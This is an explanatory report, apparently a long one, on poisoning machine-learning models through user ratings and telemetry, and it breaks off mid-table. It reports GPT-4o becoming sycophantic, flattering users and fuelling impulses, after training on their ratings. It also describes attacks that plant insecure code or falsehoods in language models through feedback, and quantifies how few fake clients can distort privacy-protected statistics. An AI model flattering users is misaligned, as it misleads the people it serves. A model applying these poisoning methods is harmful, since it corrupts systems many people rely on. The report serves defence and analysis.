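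Whether an attacker can use false rewards to make a system favour a particular option depends on how the system generalises. Suppose an editor chooses between short, medium and long suggestions and assumes that their value rises or falls in a straight line with length. An attacker can make long suggestions look best by giving short ones false low rewards. Even with no defence in place, false rewards cannot make medium suggestions look best, because the middle value on a straight line is never the highest.

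The researchers tried their test on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 95% of the cases where it predicted failure. Some errors were to be expected, because the mathematics applies exactly only to systems whose rewards and behaviour are linear in some set of features, and the researchers had to approximate the tasks that way. A large neural network isn't limited to linear functions and may lack this protection. However, the attacker in this theory can change any reward the system receives, while someone with a few fake clients controls only the rewards those clients send.

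### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Ratings can also make a model worse when no one is attacking it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

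OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, so training favours honesty. Users, on average, rate the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.95. If the operator averages the two signals, the honest answer gets 0.75 and the flattering one about 0.83, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

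OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release did not stop the update. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model, but those tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the training. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

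The damage here came from a mild preference shared by many honest people, so the operator could not respond by closing accounts, as it could after finding an attack. As with Cursor's reward failures, the operator misinterpreted the signal. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but the operator used it in training as evidence that the answer was good.

### Choosing how feedback enters training

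Depending on the problem, an operator can give some raters more weight than others, exclude ratings of answers that the prompt dictated, wait before using feedback, or require a second signal that agrees with it.

| Measure | Bulk "not spam" votes | Upvotes for a dictated falsehood | Honest users who prefer flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight raters | Helps while honest raters are the majority | Fails if the attacker rates other answers normally | No help |
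| Exclude dictated answers | Does not apply | Stops the simple version | No help |
| Delay use | Gives time to find the accounts | Gives time to find the accounts | Helps if later behaviour also counts |
| Require a second signal | Helps if the spammer can't supply it | Helps if it tests truth or security | Helps if it can overrule ratings |

#### Weighting raters

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns what people prefer and how far to trust each rater at the same time. Raters who agree with the emerging consensus gain influence, while the influence of erratic raters shrinks towards zero. The method can give a consistently wrong rater a negative trust value, in which case it reverses that rater's preferences and learns from them.

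The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. That is reasonable for a panel of hired experts, but a single attacker can open thousands of free accounts. Most users also rate only a few answers, and seldom the same ones as anybody else, so telemetry gives the method less data for comparing raters. An attacker can rate ordinary answers sensibly to build up trust and lie only about the target. An attacker can also exploit the negative values by using an account that is wrong about everything else to downvote the answer they want to promote, which the method would count as support.

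A simpler form of weighting doesn't require estimating trust. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional example from the same user.

#### Excluding answers that the prompt dictated

In the wag attack, the false sentence appears word for word in the attacker's prompt. An operator could compare each rated answer with its prompt and leave the rating out of training if the answer mostly repeats the user's text. Such a rating provides little information about the model's own judgement anyway.

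The rule would also throw away a lot of honest feedback. People ask chatbots to correct their spelling, shorten their emails and fix their code, and good answers to those requests repeat most of the prompt. The rule would miss the attack on code too, because the prompt contained only one short setting and the model wrote the rest. Searching for "flip a coin" is no better, because Hillel and colleagues got similar results with random numbers and games.

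A more general check would remove the unusual instructions and calculate how likely the model is to give the same answer to the question alone. If the answer is very unlikely without the instructions, the user probably dictated it. This takes extra computation for every rating, and someone has to decide which part of a prompt counts as the question. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown how well either check works.

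#### Delaying use

If an operator holds ratings for a month before training on them, staff have time to discover, for example, that 300 of the accounts submitting ratings belong to one person, and to delete those ratings before any model is trained on them. The delay also slows attackers' trial and error, because they wait longer to see whether a trick worked.

A delay also allows time for better evidence. An accepted piece of code may still be in use a month later, or its author may replace it the next day because it failed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and a user may stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always agrees.

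Waiting does more harm to some products than to others. A company that updates its chatbot every few months loses little by waiting. Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current model, which is replaced many times in a month. Spam filters can't wait long either, since spammers change their messages constantly. Their operators could respond to new campaigns with quick, temporary rules and train the main model only on older votes.

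#### Requiring a second, independent signal

Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* tells people not to worry about accidentally marking a legitimate message as spam, because most providers look for multiple reports before they act. This works well against accidents, since two people rarely report the same message by mistake, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts can simply report it from as many of them as needed.

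A second signal adds security only if the attacker can't supply it along with the first. The user's editor reports both that a suggestion was accepted and that the code stayed in the project, so a fake client can forge both. A security scanner on the operator's own server doesn't rely on those reports, so it would catch code that switches off a website check however many people had accepted it. For spam, the operator could compare a "not spam" vote with the sender's record across the whole service, which would be harder for an attacker with a few hundred accounts to change.

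Many answers can't be checked automatically the way a scanner checks code. No program can reliably decide whether advice about a family quarrel was wise, for example, and the GPT-4o update went wrong on conversations of that kind. Operators can pay trained reviewers to judge a sample, but each label costs far more than a thumbs-up.

If the operator averages user ratings with check results, enough thumbs-up can outweigh a failed check, as in the example with honest and flattering answers. The operator can prevent this by removing any answer that fails a check from the upvoted examples, however many thumbs-up it has. This rule suits checks that are rarely wrong, such as a test that the code must pass. With a less reliable check, it would discard many good answers, and the model would learn the check's mistakes instead of the users'.

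## Judging how likely an attack is

Holding ratings back for a month, paying reviewers and discarding doubtful feedback all cost money or make a model worse, so an operator has to decide how much protection a pipeline needs. That depends on who would gain from poisoning it, how cheaply they could do so and how long staff would take to notice. Experiments show what attackers could do, but there is much less public evidence of real attacks, and in most of the famous cases nobody has shown that a trained model changed.

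### What the public incidents show

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and suspended it within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them grossly offensive (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*). Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. According to NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), Tay updated in real time from its conversations, and this was the first real-world poisoning attack.

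It isn't clear that those updates caused the abuse. PCWorld reported that Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people suspected the phrase "repeat after me". A chatbot can echo a user's words without any retraining. Many observers believed that Tay also learned the phrases it echoed, which would be poisoning. Confirming that would require comparing the model before and after the updates, or finding the planted phrases in replies to people who had not asked for them. Microsoft published no such comparison.

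Cinà and colleagues also count one case as poisoning in which extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to manipulate Google's image search. But a search engine can show new pictures because it has indexed them, without any change to a model.

The antivirus industry has better-documented cases, because false data disrupted customers' computers. In an experiment presented in 2010, Kaspersky Lab created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files, that they were malicious. Kaspersky wanted to prove that its rivals copied its verdicts. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten files dangerous, with as many as 14 companies flagging the same file. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees claimed Kaspersky had later sabotaged rivals with doctored files.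 Kaspersky denied this and said that an unknown party had tricked it in the same way in 2012.

Someone did doctor files, whoever it was. In March 2013, customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program was quarantining a piece of printer code. Dennis Batchelder, the company's antimalware research director, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file, Microsoft had ruled the copy malicious, and the real file looked so similar that the program blocked it too. Batchelder's team later found thousands of altered files. A competitor, AVG, received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, until it built filters to catch them.

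In these cases, false data changed the verdicts of a real product. Reuters does not say whether a trained model or a list of known file patterns made the match, so the story shows that shared data was poisoned but not that a model was.

In another case, McAfee researchers found many variants of one type of ransomware on VirusTotal, all with the same compile time. Someone had used an automatic tool to rewrite the original file, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Several companies labelled the variants as that ransomware even though most of them would not run. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study* concludes that the variants poisoned the data from which detectors learn. The false labels are good evidence that the data was contaminated. However, neither account reports measurements of a detector before and after retraining, and existing detectors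 may have flagged the variants just because they resembled the original.

The clearest recent case of user feedback changing a production model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which involved no attacker. According to OpenAI, users' ratings helped make the model more sycophantic, so ratings can affect how a released model behaves. No operator appears to have confirmed in 2025 or 2026 that an attacker changed a production model this way. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), which warned businesses about poisoning this December, used the laboratory experiment with 250 documents as its main evidence. The Commodore 64 exercise changed only dashboards. The attempts on Gmail show that spammers consider poisoning worth trying, but not how often it works.

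### What practitioners report

Researchers often write that industry fears poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites *Adversarial Machine Learning–Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) for this claim. For the 2020 study, a Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack but only 36% of the total. The question was about harm, so an organisation could choose poisoning and still think it very unlikely. One financial company mentioned Tay in explaining its worry, so an ambiguous incident probably influenced the answers.

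For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared. They found nothing that predicted which organisations had faced threats. An operator therefore can't use this survey to estimate its own risk from its size or sector, though a sample of 139 could easily miss a real pattern.

Vendors report much higher numbers. In 2025 IO, which sells compliance software, announced that 26% of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. That would be nearly 800 organisations, compared with a handful of documented cases in public catalogues. Many respondents probably counted any tampered data or misled chatbot as poisoning, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than companies hiding attacks, though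 they do hide them. The survey is better evidence that security managers are concerned about poisoning than that these attacks happened, because few organisations could carry out the investigation needed to confirm that an attack changed a model. IO also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

### Why attacks may be rarer than the research suggests

NIST calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over training. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks on AI with how 271 practitioners use AI. Every type of attack was possible against some real systems, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that outsiders seldom have.

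Cinà and colleagues describe three poisoning methods and their limits. An attacker who swaps labels needs to control a lot of the data, and the wrong labels may look suspicious. A subtler method makes small changes to examples and leaves their labels looking correct, but the published version assumes the attacker can alter the entire training set. A third method crafts an image that the model represents internally in almost the same way as the image the attacker wants it to misclassify. This fails if training also updates the layers that compute the representation. Cursor's training adjusts all of Composer's weights, so this kind of method would be a poor choice against Composer.

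The number of clients an attacker must control is another obstacle. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) puts the realistic maximum in commercial federated learning at 0.1% of clients if the attacker feeds false data to ordinary clients, and 0.01% if the attacker has to alter the software so that it sends harmful model updates. Many earlier experiments had assumed 20% or more, which for a keyboard app on a billion phones would mean taking over 200 million of them.

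If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 1,000 clients for each round of training, each round combines an average of one malicious update with 999 honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed stronger attacks than those in earlier papers, but with realistic numbers of malicious clients, these attacks barely reduced overall accuracy once the server used simple defences that need little computation, such as a limit on the size of each update. NIST also notes that an attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of clients to make a federated model worse in general, and that most backdoors planted through malicious clients fade if those clients stop taking part regularly.

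Attackers also have little reason to spend weeks poisoning a detector's training data if they can get past it by blurring a logo. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

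### Where the sceptical case is weaker

The argument that attackers lack access is much weaker for telemetry than for most training data, because anyone who can install the product can send reports. NIST observes that the attackers in all its real-world cases (Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal) relied on the operator to keep updating a released system with new data.

A maximum of 0.1% is sensible if every client is a real phone that an attacker has to take over, but less so if fake accounts are easy to create. The script that Wang and colleagues wrote for Waze could register 1,000 accounts a day. At that rate, an attacker would reach 0.1% of a million users in one day but would need nearly three years to reach 0.1% of a billion, although they could run several scripts at once. Size therefore protects a popular phone keyboard far better than a start-up's code editor.

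The federated result also depends on limiting what each client contributes. F-Secure's server had no such limit, and one client out of 3,149 (0.03%) could move rare program launches into the least suspicious category.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Someone who wants a coding assistant to suggest insecure code for one payment library doesn't need to do that, and would prefer not to. According to NIST's taxonomy, the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a subgroup of the data grows with the subgroup's size, so attacking a small subgroup takes few. The taxonomy also cites a mathematical result that rules out a general defence against subgroup attacks.

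Experiments since 2025 have made targeted attacks look easier. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one, and Hillel and colleagues used 200 ratings to make a small model write insecure code in most of its answers. Neither team measured how often people attempt such attacks. Greater ease makes an attack more likely only where somebody would gain from it.

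Frequent retraining helps both attackers and operators. If an operator retrains a model every five hours, an attacker can test almost five versions of an attack per day. But once the attacker stops, honest reports may also weaken a backdoor sooner than they would if the operator retrained only twice a year.

There may also be attacks that nobody has found or disclosed. A targeted attack barely affects ordinary accuracy figures, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that targeted attacks are rare. It is stronger evidence that general sabotage is rare, because users would complain if a product became worse at everything. However, the possibility of hidden attacks can't justify any particular budget, since the same argument would support assuming any number of attacks. It makes more sense to look at who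 would want to attack a given product.

### Who would profit, and how soon the operator would notice

The delays in this table are rough estimates, except that Microsoft's six hours gives some basis for the first figure on malware detection.

| Pipeline | Who would profit | Public evidence of attempts | How the operator would find out | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Spammers; a company that wants a rival's mail blocked | Strong | Users report spam in their inboxes; few notice missing mail | Hours for spam that gets through, weeks for blocked mail |
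| Malware detector | Malware authors; rivals | Strong for doctored files, weak for retrained models | Customers call about blocked files; missed malware causes no complaint until someone finds the break-in | Hours for blocked files, months for missed malware |
| Recommendations | Sellers, creators, political campaigners | Strong for fake ratings, weak for retrained models | An item rises suddenly, or its competitors complain | Days to weeks |
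| Coding assistant | Anyone who wants insecure code, or their own software package, in many products | No confirmed case | A reviewer or security scanner finds the same flaw in many projects | Months |
| Spacecraft monitoring | A hostile state | No confirmed case | Engineers investigate after something goes wrong | Months or longer |

For the same product, how long an error goes unnoticed depends on the direction of the error. If a detector blocks a printer file, people call the same day, but if it has learned to ignore a piece of malware, it produces no alert. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar problem with spam. A dishonest company sends people spam containing a competitor's name until their filters associate the name with spam and hide the competitor's real offers. The competitor finds out only when a customer asks why the emails stopped.

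Spacecraft monitoring differs from the other cases because members of the public can't create accounts and submit data. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on space systems, describes an intruder who poisons the training data of a detector that monitors the craft's telemetry. The operator later uploads the retrained detector as a routine update, and it fails to detect the intrusion. The catalogue gives this technique a notional risk score but reports no incident. The attacker first has to gain access to the training data, so an attack is less likely than on a spam filter, but a successful one could end a mission. It therefore makes sense to spend mainly on controlling who can change the data and keeping a trusted earlier version of the model and its dataset. According to SPARTA, a repair may not find every behaviour the poisoning affected.

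An operator can compare how long a flaw will probably take to find with the time between updates. If a coding assistant gets a new version every five hours and nobody notices an insecure habit for 30 days, the company will release 144 versions that may all contain the flaw. Users may also strengthen it by accepting the insecure code. If a malware detector gets a weekly update and someone works out within six hours why it wrongly blocks a printer file, it will probably need only one correction.

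The right level of protection depends on these comparisons. If a company trains a model on crash reports to decide which bugs its engineers should read first, an outsider would gain little by changing the order, and the engineers would soon notice irrelevant bugs at the top. Basic format checks and a limit on reports per client are probably enough. The operator of a large spam filter, however, should assume that someone is already trying to poison it, and should pay for continuous defence.

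A coding assistant is harder to judge because nobody has confirmed an attack. But free accounts are easy to open, and insecure code could end up in thousands of products and go unnoticed for months. A company that waits for a public case before it limits accounts and scans accepted code could be the first one attacked. The argument for acting early is weaker if the company trains only on reports from identified business customers, or uses acceptances only to decide when to show a suggestion.

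### What governments ask of operators

NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. It suggests defending against targeted poisoning by controlling access to training data, cleaning the data and recording where the data came from.

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave more practical advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which they wrote with their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. This guidance isn't binding either, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

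The most important advice for telemetry is to retest a model each time new data or user feedback enters it, and to protect that feedback as carefully as any other training data. On a five-hour cycle, only automated tests are fast enough. The agencies also advise operators to check for suspicious data before every training run and to keep a signed record of all changes to the dataset. If the database fails its certificate check, the operator should abort the run and audit the data. Signed records can't detect a report that was already false when it arrived, only changes made to it afterward.

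Some of the agencies' advice doesn't suit telemetry well. They recommend using only authoritative sources where possible, but an operator who wants to learn from the public's behaviour has to accept reports from the public. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but this helps only if the new data cover what the attacker is targeting.

The speed and size of a change allow a reasonable first guess at whether it is drift or poisoning, but attacks can look like drift and harmless changes can look like attacks. NSA, CISA and FBI say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack. However, F-Secure's smaller attack was hidden among ordinary daily changes, and an attacker who sends a few reports every hour will also look like drift. A legitimate software update can look like an attack because it can change millions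 of reports overnight.

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* is binding, though it does not apply yet. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This second requirement could apply to a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' reactions to its rankings, even if no one attacks it.

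Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum share of poisoned data and prescribes no particular test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Most spam filters, shopping recommendations and code editors are unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 15 will probably not apply to them.

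In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether weekly retraining on new telemetry would count as "significant changes in their designs", since retraining can change a model's behaviour greatly without changing its design.

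## Checking who sent a report, including when the data are private

An operator can limit fake clients only if it can tell one sender from another. The usual checks, from weakest to strongest, are a key inside the client, an account, a paid licence and attestation. An operator can combine any of them with a limit on how often each sender can report. Stronger checks make fake senders harder to create, but they shut out more honest users. They can also conflict with privacy, because an operator that protects its users well may not know which reports came from the same person.

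### What the checks stop and what they cost

An operator can ship a key inside the client and have the client sign each report with it, which stops people who have only copied the message format. This doesn't affect honest users until the operator retires an old key, which excludes anyone who hasn't updated the software from the data. But an attacker can extract the key from the client, as Naumann warned, and use it to sign reports from any number of invented clients. In an open-source editor, the key would be in the published code.

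If senders need accounts, the operator can count each account's reports and delete them later if they turn out to be false. But an attacker can buy accounts. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) cites black-market prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account and $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. At these old prices, 10,000 fake senders would cost between $40 and $5,000. Requiring accounts also means that honest users have to sign in and let the operator identify them, and the data will not include those who refuse.

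Requiring a paid licence raises the price of fake senders much further. At $20 a month each, 10,000 of them would cost $200,000 a month, which would deter most people who want to shift a large average. The fee would not protect the little-used payment library in the earlier example, where 60 fake clients could supply 60% of the data for $1,200. Attackers can also use stolen cards, free trials or a real customer's login. The operator also loses the data from its free users, who may be the majority and may work differently from paying users.

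Attestation ties a report to a real device running the real app. In Apple's version, the app creates a key inside the Secure Enclave, a protected processor that keeps keys away from the rest of the phone. The app then asks Apple to certify the key, and uses it to sign what it sends to the operator's server. A script on a rented server or a modified copy of the app can't do this. Attestation should also stop install fraudsters from relaying forged reports through their own apps on other people's phones, because the certificate is for one particular app.

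Attestation fails if the attacker controls the operating system underneath a genuine app. Apple's *DeviceCheck* documentation warns that the service "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system" and advises developers to treat the result as one part of a risk assessment. Keys can also leak. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), Google adjusts its verdicts on devices when it sees excessive activity or evidence that someone has compromised a key. An attacker with money can also buy phones. If used ones cost $50 each, 10,000 would cost $500,000, though the attacker could reuse them in later attacks.

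Some honest users fail attestation. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a phone passes the standard check only if it runs a certified manufacturer's version of Android and has a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The strictest check also requires a security update within the last year, which excludes people whose phone maker has stopped issuing them. Someone who has installed an alternative version of Android for privacy may fail both. As a partial remedy, guidelines for a digital identity wallet from BMI, Germany's interior ministry, point to Key Attestation, a separate Android feature that an app can use to prove that the phone started up unmodified. This could work on versions of Android without Google's services.

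Rate limits on senders work only alongside one of these checks, because an attacker who can freely invent senders will just invent more. If each account may send ten reports a day, an attacker who wants to send 100,000 a day needs 10,000 accounts. The limit mostly harms unusually heavy users. In F-Secure's data, the busiest client reported about 62 times as many process launches as the average client, and a limit of ten times the average would have discarded most of the busiest client's launches.

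### Genuine clients that report false behaviour

Attestation gives the operator good evidence that the software recorded an event faithfully, but no evidence that the person behind the event was honest. Simon Weckert's 99 phones were real and ran the real Google Maps app, so they could have passed every one of these checks and still made the app show a traffic jam on an empty street. Similarly, a paying customer can open an unmodified code editor and repeatedly accept insecure suggestions, or have an automation tool press Tab to accept them.

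Identity checks still help against this kind of attack because they let the operator look at a sender's history. The operator can't judge a single accepted suggestion on its own. But if 300 accounts were opened on the same day, report from the same network address, and accept only suggestions that involve one library, they probably belong to one person.

### What privacy protections take away

The history used to detect fake accounts also reveals what honest people do. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) describes a typical case. Mozilla wanted to know when a website suddenly became slow in Firefox so its engineers could fix the cause, but collecting this data directly would have meant recording which sites each person visited.

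Operators can avoid such records in several ways, but each removes information used for detection. Dropping network addresses, as Mozilla's decoder does, makes it harder to link reports from one sender. If clients add random noise before sending, an individual report contains almost no information, so staff can't tell a forged report from a genuine one. If the operator receives only totals, it has no individual reports to examine, and if it later discovers a fake client, it can't subtract that client's contribution.

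One compromise is for the client to send its encrypted report through a proxy run by another organisation, using a standard called Oblivious HTTP. The proxy can identify the sender but can't read the report, which the operator decrypts without learning who sent it. The proxy can therefore check accounts and enforce rate limits, but it can't detect that 300 accounts all accept the same suggestions, because that information is encrypted.

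Apple lets an operator store two bits of history for each device on Apple's servers. The operator can use one of them to mark a device it has judged fraudulent. When the device returns, the operator can see the mark without having kept a record of what the device's owner did. The operator still has to detect the first fraud from each device.

### Adding noise to every report

In local differential privacy, the client replaces its true value with a partly random one before sending it, which gives each user a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The operator corrects for the noise when it adds up the reports. Cao and colleagues list several large deployments, including ones by Google to collect default home pages in Chrome, by Microsoft to collect application use in Windows 10, and by Apple to collect popular emojis.

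The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. The probability that a client sends any given report must not differ by more than a factor of e^ε (about 2.72 at ε = 1) between any two true values the client might hold. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Suppose each client has one of 100 possible home pages. In the simplest scheme, randomized response, it reports its true page with probability p and each of the other 99 with probability q:

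p = e^ε / (e^ε + 99)  and  q = 1 / (e^ε + 99)

At ε = 1, p is 0.02672 and q is 0.00983. A client therefore tells the truth less than 3% of the time, which is why a single report reveals so little. If a share f of clients really use a page, the share of reports that name it is on average f × p + (1 − f) × q. The operator solves this for f to get its estimate:

estimated share = (observed share − q) / (p − q)

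#### How 1% of senders become 59%

Now suppose that 1% of senders are fake and all of them name a page that nobody uses. They skip the noise, since it runs on their own machines. The honest 99% name the page by chance with probability q, so the observed share is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00983 = 0.01973

and the estimate is

(0.01973 − 0.00983) / (0.02672 − 0.00983) = 0.586

The operator concludes that about 59% of clients use a page that none of them use.

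The reason is easier to see in counts of reports. If 100,000 honest clients reported and none used the page, about 983 would name it by chance. If all of them used it, about 2,672 would. The difference is only 1,689 reports, so 1,000 fake clients cover 59% of it, and each counts as much as 58.6 honest ones.

With only two options, such as "accepted" and "rejected", p is 0.7311 and q is 0.2689. The observed share for an option nobody chose is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2689, or 0.2762, and the estimate is

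(0.2762 − 0.2689) / (0.7311 − 0.2689) = 0.016

With two options, the same 1% of fake senders produce a false share of about 1.6%. Honest clients then report their true answer 73% of the time, so their reports count for far more relative to the fake ones.

An attacker would probably aim lower than 59%, because staff would notice if an unknown home page became the most popular one overnight. In a group of a million senders, 500 fake ones are enough to give an unused page an estimated share of about 2.9%. Random noise in honest reports would typically shift that estimate by only 0.6 percentage points. At the prices above, those 500 accounts would cost between $2 and $250.

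#### Choosing a different scheme

Cao and colleagues prove that stronger privacy makes this attack more powerful in all three schemes they studied, because honest clients add more noise while fake ones add none. The choice of scheme matters at least as much as the level of privacy. In one alternative, each client sends 100 binary digits, one for each option. The digit for the true option is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other digit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The table uses Cao and colleagues' formulas to show the false share that 1% of senders can give an unused option.

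| Scheme | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response, 2 options | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Randomized response, 100 options | 154% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Row of digits, any number of options | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

An operator with 100 options could therefore cut the attack at ε = 1 from 59% to 3.2% by switching schemes, without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the reports would be longer. Raising ε to 4 instead has a similar effect, but a client would report its true home page 36% of the time.

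The amplification depends on fake clients skipping the noise. Cao and colleagues also tested an attack in which each fake client starts from the target option and adds noise as instructed. That attack gains only 1 percentage point when 1% of senders are fake and nobody else uses the option. Attestation is therefore especially useful here, even though it can't stop people from lying. A genuine client adds noise to whatever false value its user gives it, so the attacker loses the amplification.

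#### Attacks on rankings, and partial defences

Some operators only want to know which options are most popular. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fake clients that made up 5% of senders pushed ten items the attacker chose into the top 15 on all three datasets (synthetic data, San Francisco fire alarms and US census records).

The researchers tried two main defences. One rescales the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. In the 59% example, this would reduce the false share to about 37% if there were very many clients and at least one other page were also unused. Rescaling does not correct rankings, because it keeps the options in the same order.

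The other looks for fake clients in the row-of-digits scheme. When an attacker promotes ten options at once, the same ten digits are 1 in every fake row, and the noise in honest clients' reports would rarely produce that combination in so many rows. The next table gives the total false share gained by ten options on the census data when 5% of senders were fake. In the hashing scheme, shown in the table's last row, each client sorts the options into a few groups by a random rule and then reports the group containing its own option, with noise added.

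| Scheme | No defence | Rescaling | Removing suspected fakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 272% | 43% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Row of digits | 158% | 46% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Hashing | 118% | 43% | 118% | 43% |

The one clear success depended on how the attack was carried out. Detection failed when the attacker promoted only one or two options or controlled 0.1% of senders or fewer. It also failed when each fake client promoted a random selection of the ten options, because no single combination appeared often enough to stand out. In randomized response, a report contains only the name of one option, so a fake report looks exactly like an honest one.

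A third method is designed to identify the promoted option when there is only one, and it works better the more fake clients there are. Attacks can also distort statistics other than simple counts. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked noisy statistics about social networks, such as how well connected a person is, and neither of the defences they tried effectively offset the damage.

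#### Better detection in 2025

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, noticed that the fake rows in Cao and colleagues' attack all have the same total, which the earlier method had missed. Each fake client adds extra 1s at random positions in its row so that the total matches the average for an honest row, but honest totals vary around that average. Li and colleagues compare the number of rows with each total against the number expected from honest noise, then check which of the suspicious rows support the same options.

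They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every fake client without flagging any honest one. Their method scored about 0.8 in most tests, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier one. It also detected attackers who promoted random selections. They then designed an attack that varies the totals as noise from honest clients would, and their method scored 0 against it.

Their fallback detects whether an attack took place but doesn't identify the fake clients. It adds up the estimated counts of the options that stand clearly above the noise. If the total exceeds the number of clients, someone has probably inflated it, and the method raises an alarm. In most settings, it was right in all 40 trials, half of which contained an attack. But against the stealthy attack with 1% of senders fake, its accuracy was 98% at best and 50%, the same as guessing, in several settings.

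The alarm did better on randomized response, where nobody can pick out the fake clients. It was right in every trial with 1% fake senders at ε = 0.5. In those tests the attacker promoted ten of at least 296 options, so the distortion was larger than in the example with 100 home pages. A cautious attacker would be harder to catch. After an alarm, the operator can collect the data again or correct the estimates. Li and colleagues found that the most useful correction was a familiar one, removing negative shares and making the rest add up to 100%.

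### Splitting a report between two servers

Adding noise to each report gives fake clients their extra influence, so another approach hides the reports without adding noise. Prio, a cryptographic design, does this by splitting each value between two servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardizing this approach as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP).

Suppose three clients each hold a number from 0 to 10, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock wraps around at 12. Each client sends the first server a random number and the second server the number that, added to the first, gives the client's true value.

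| | True value | First server gets | Second server gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 7 | 58 | 50 |
| Client B | 3 | 20 | 84 |
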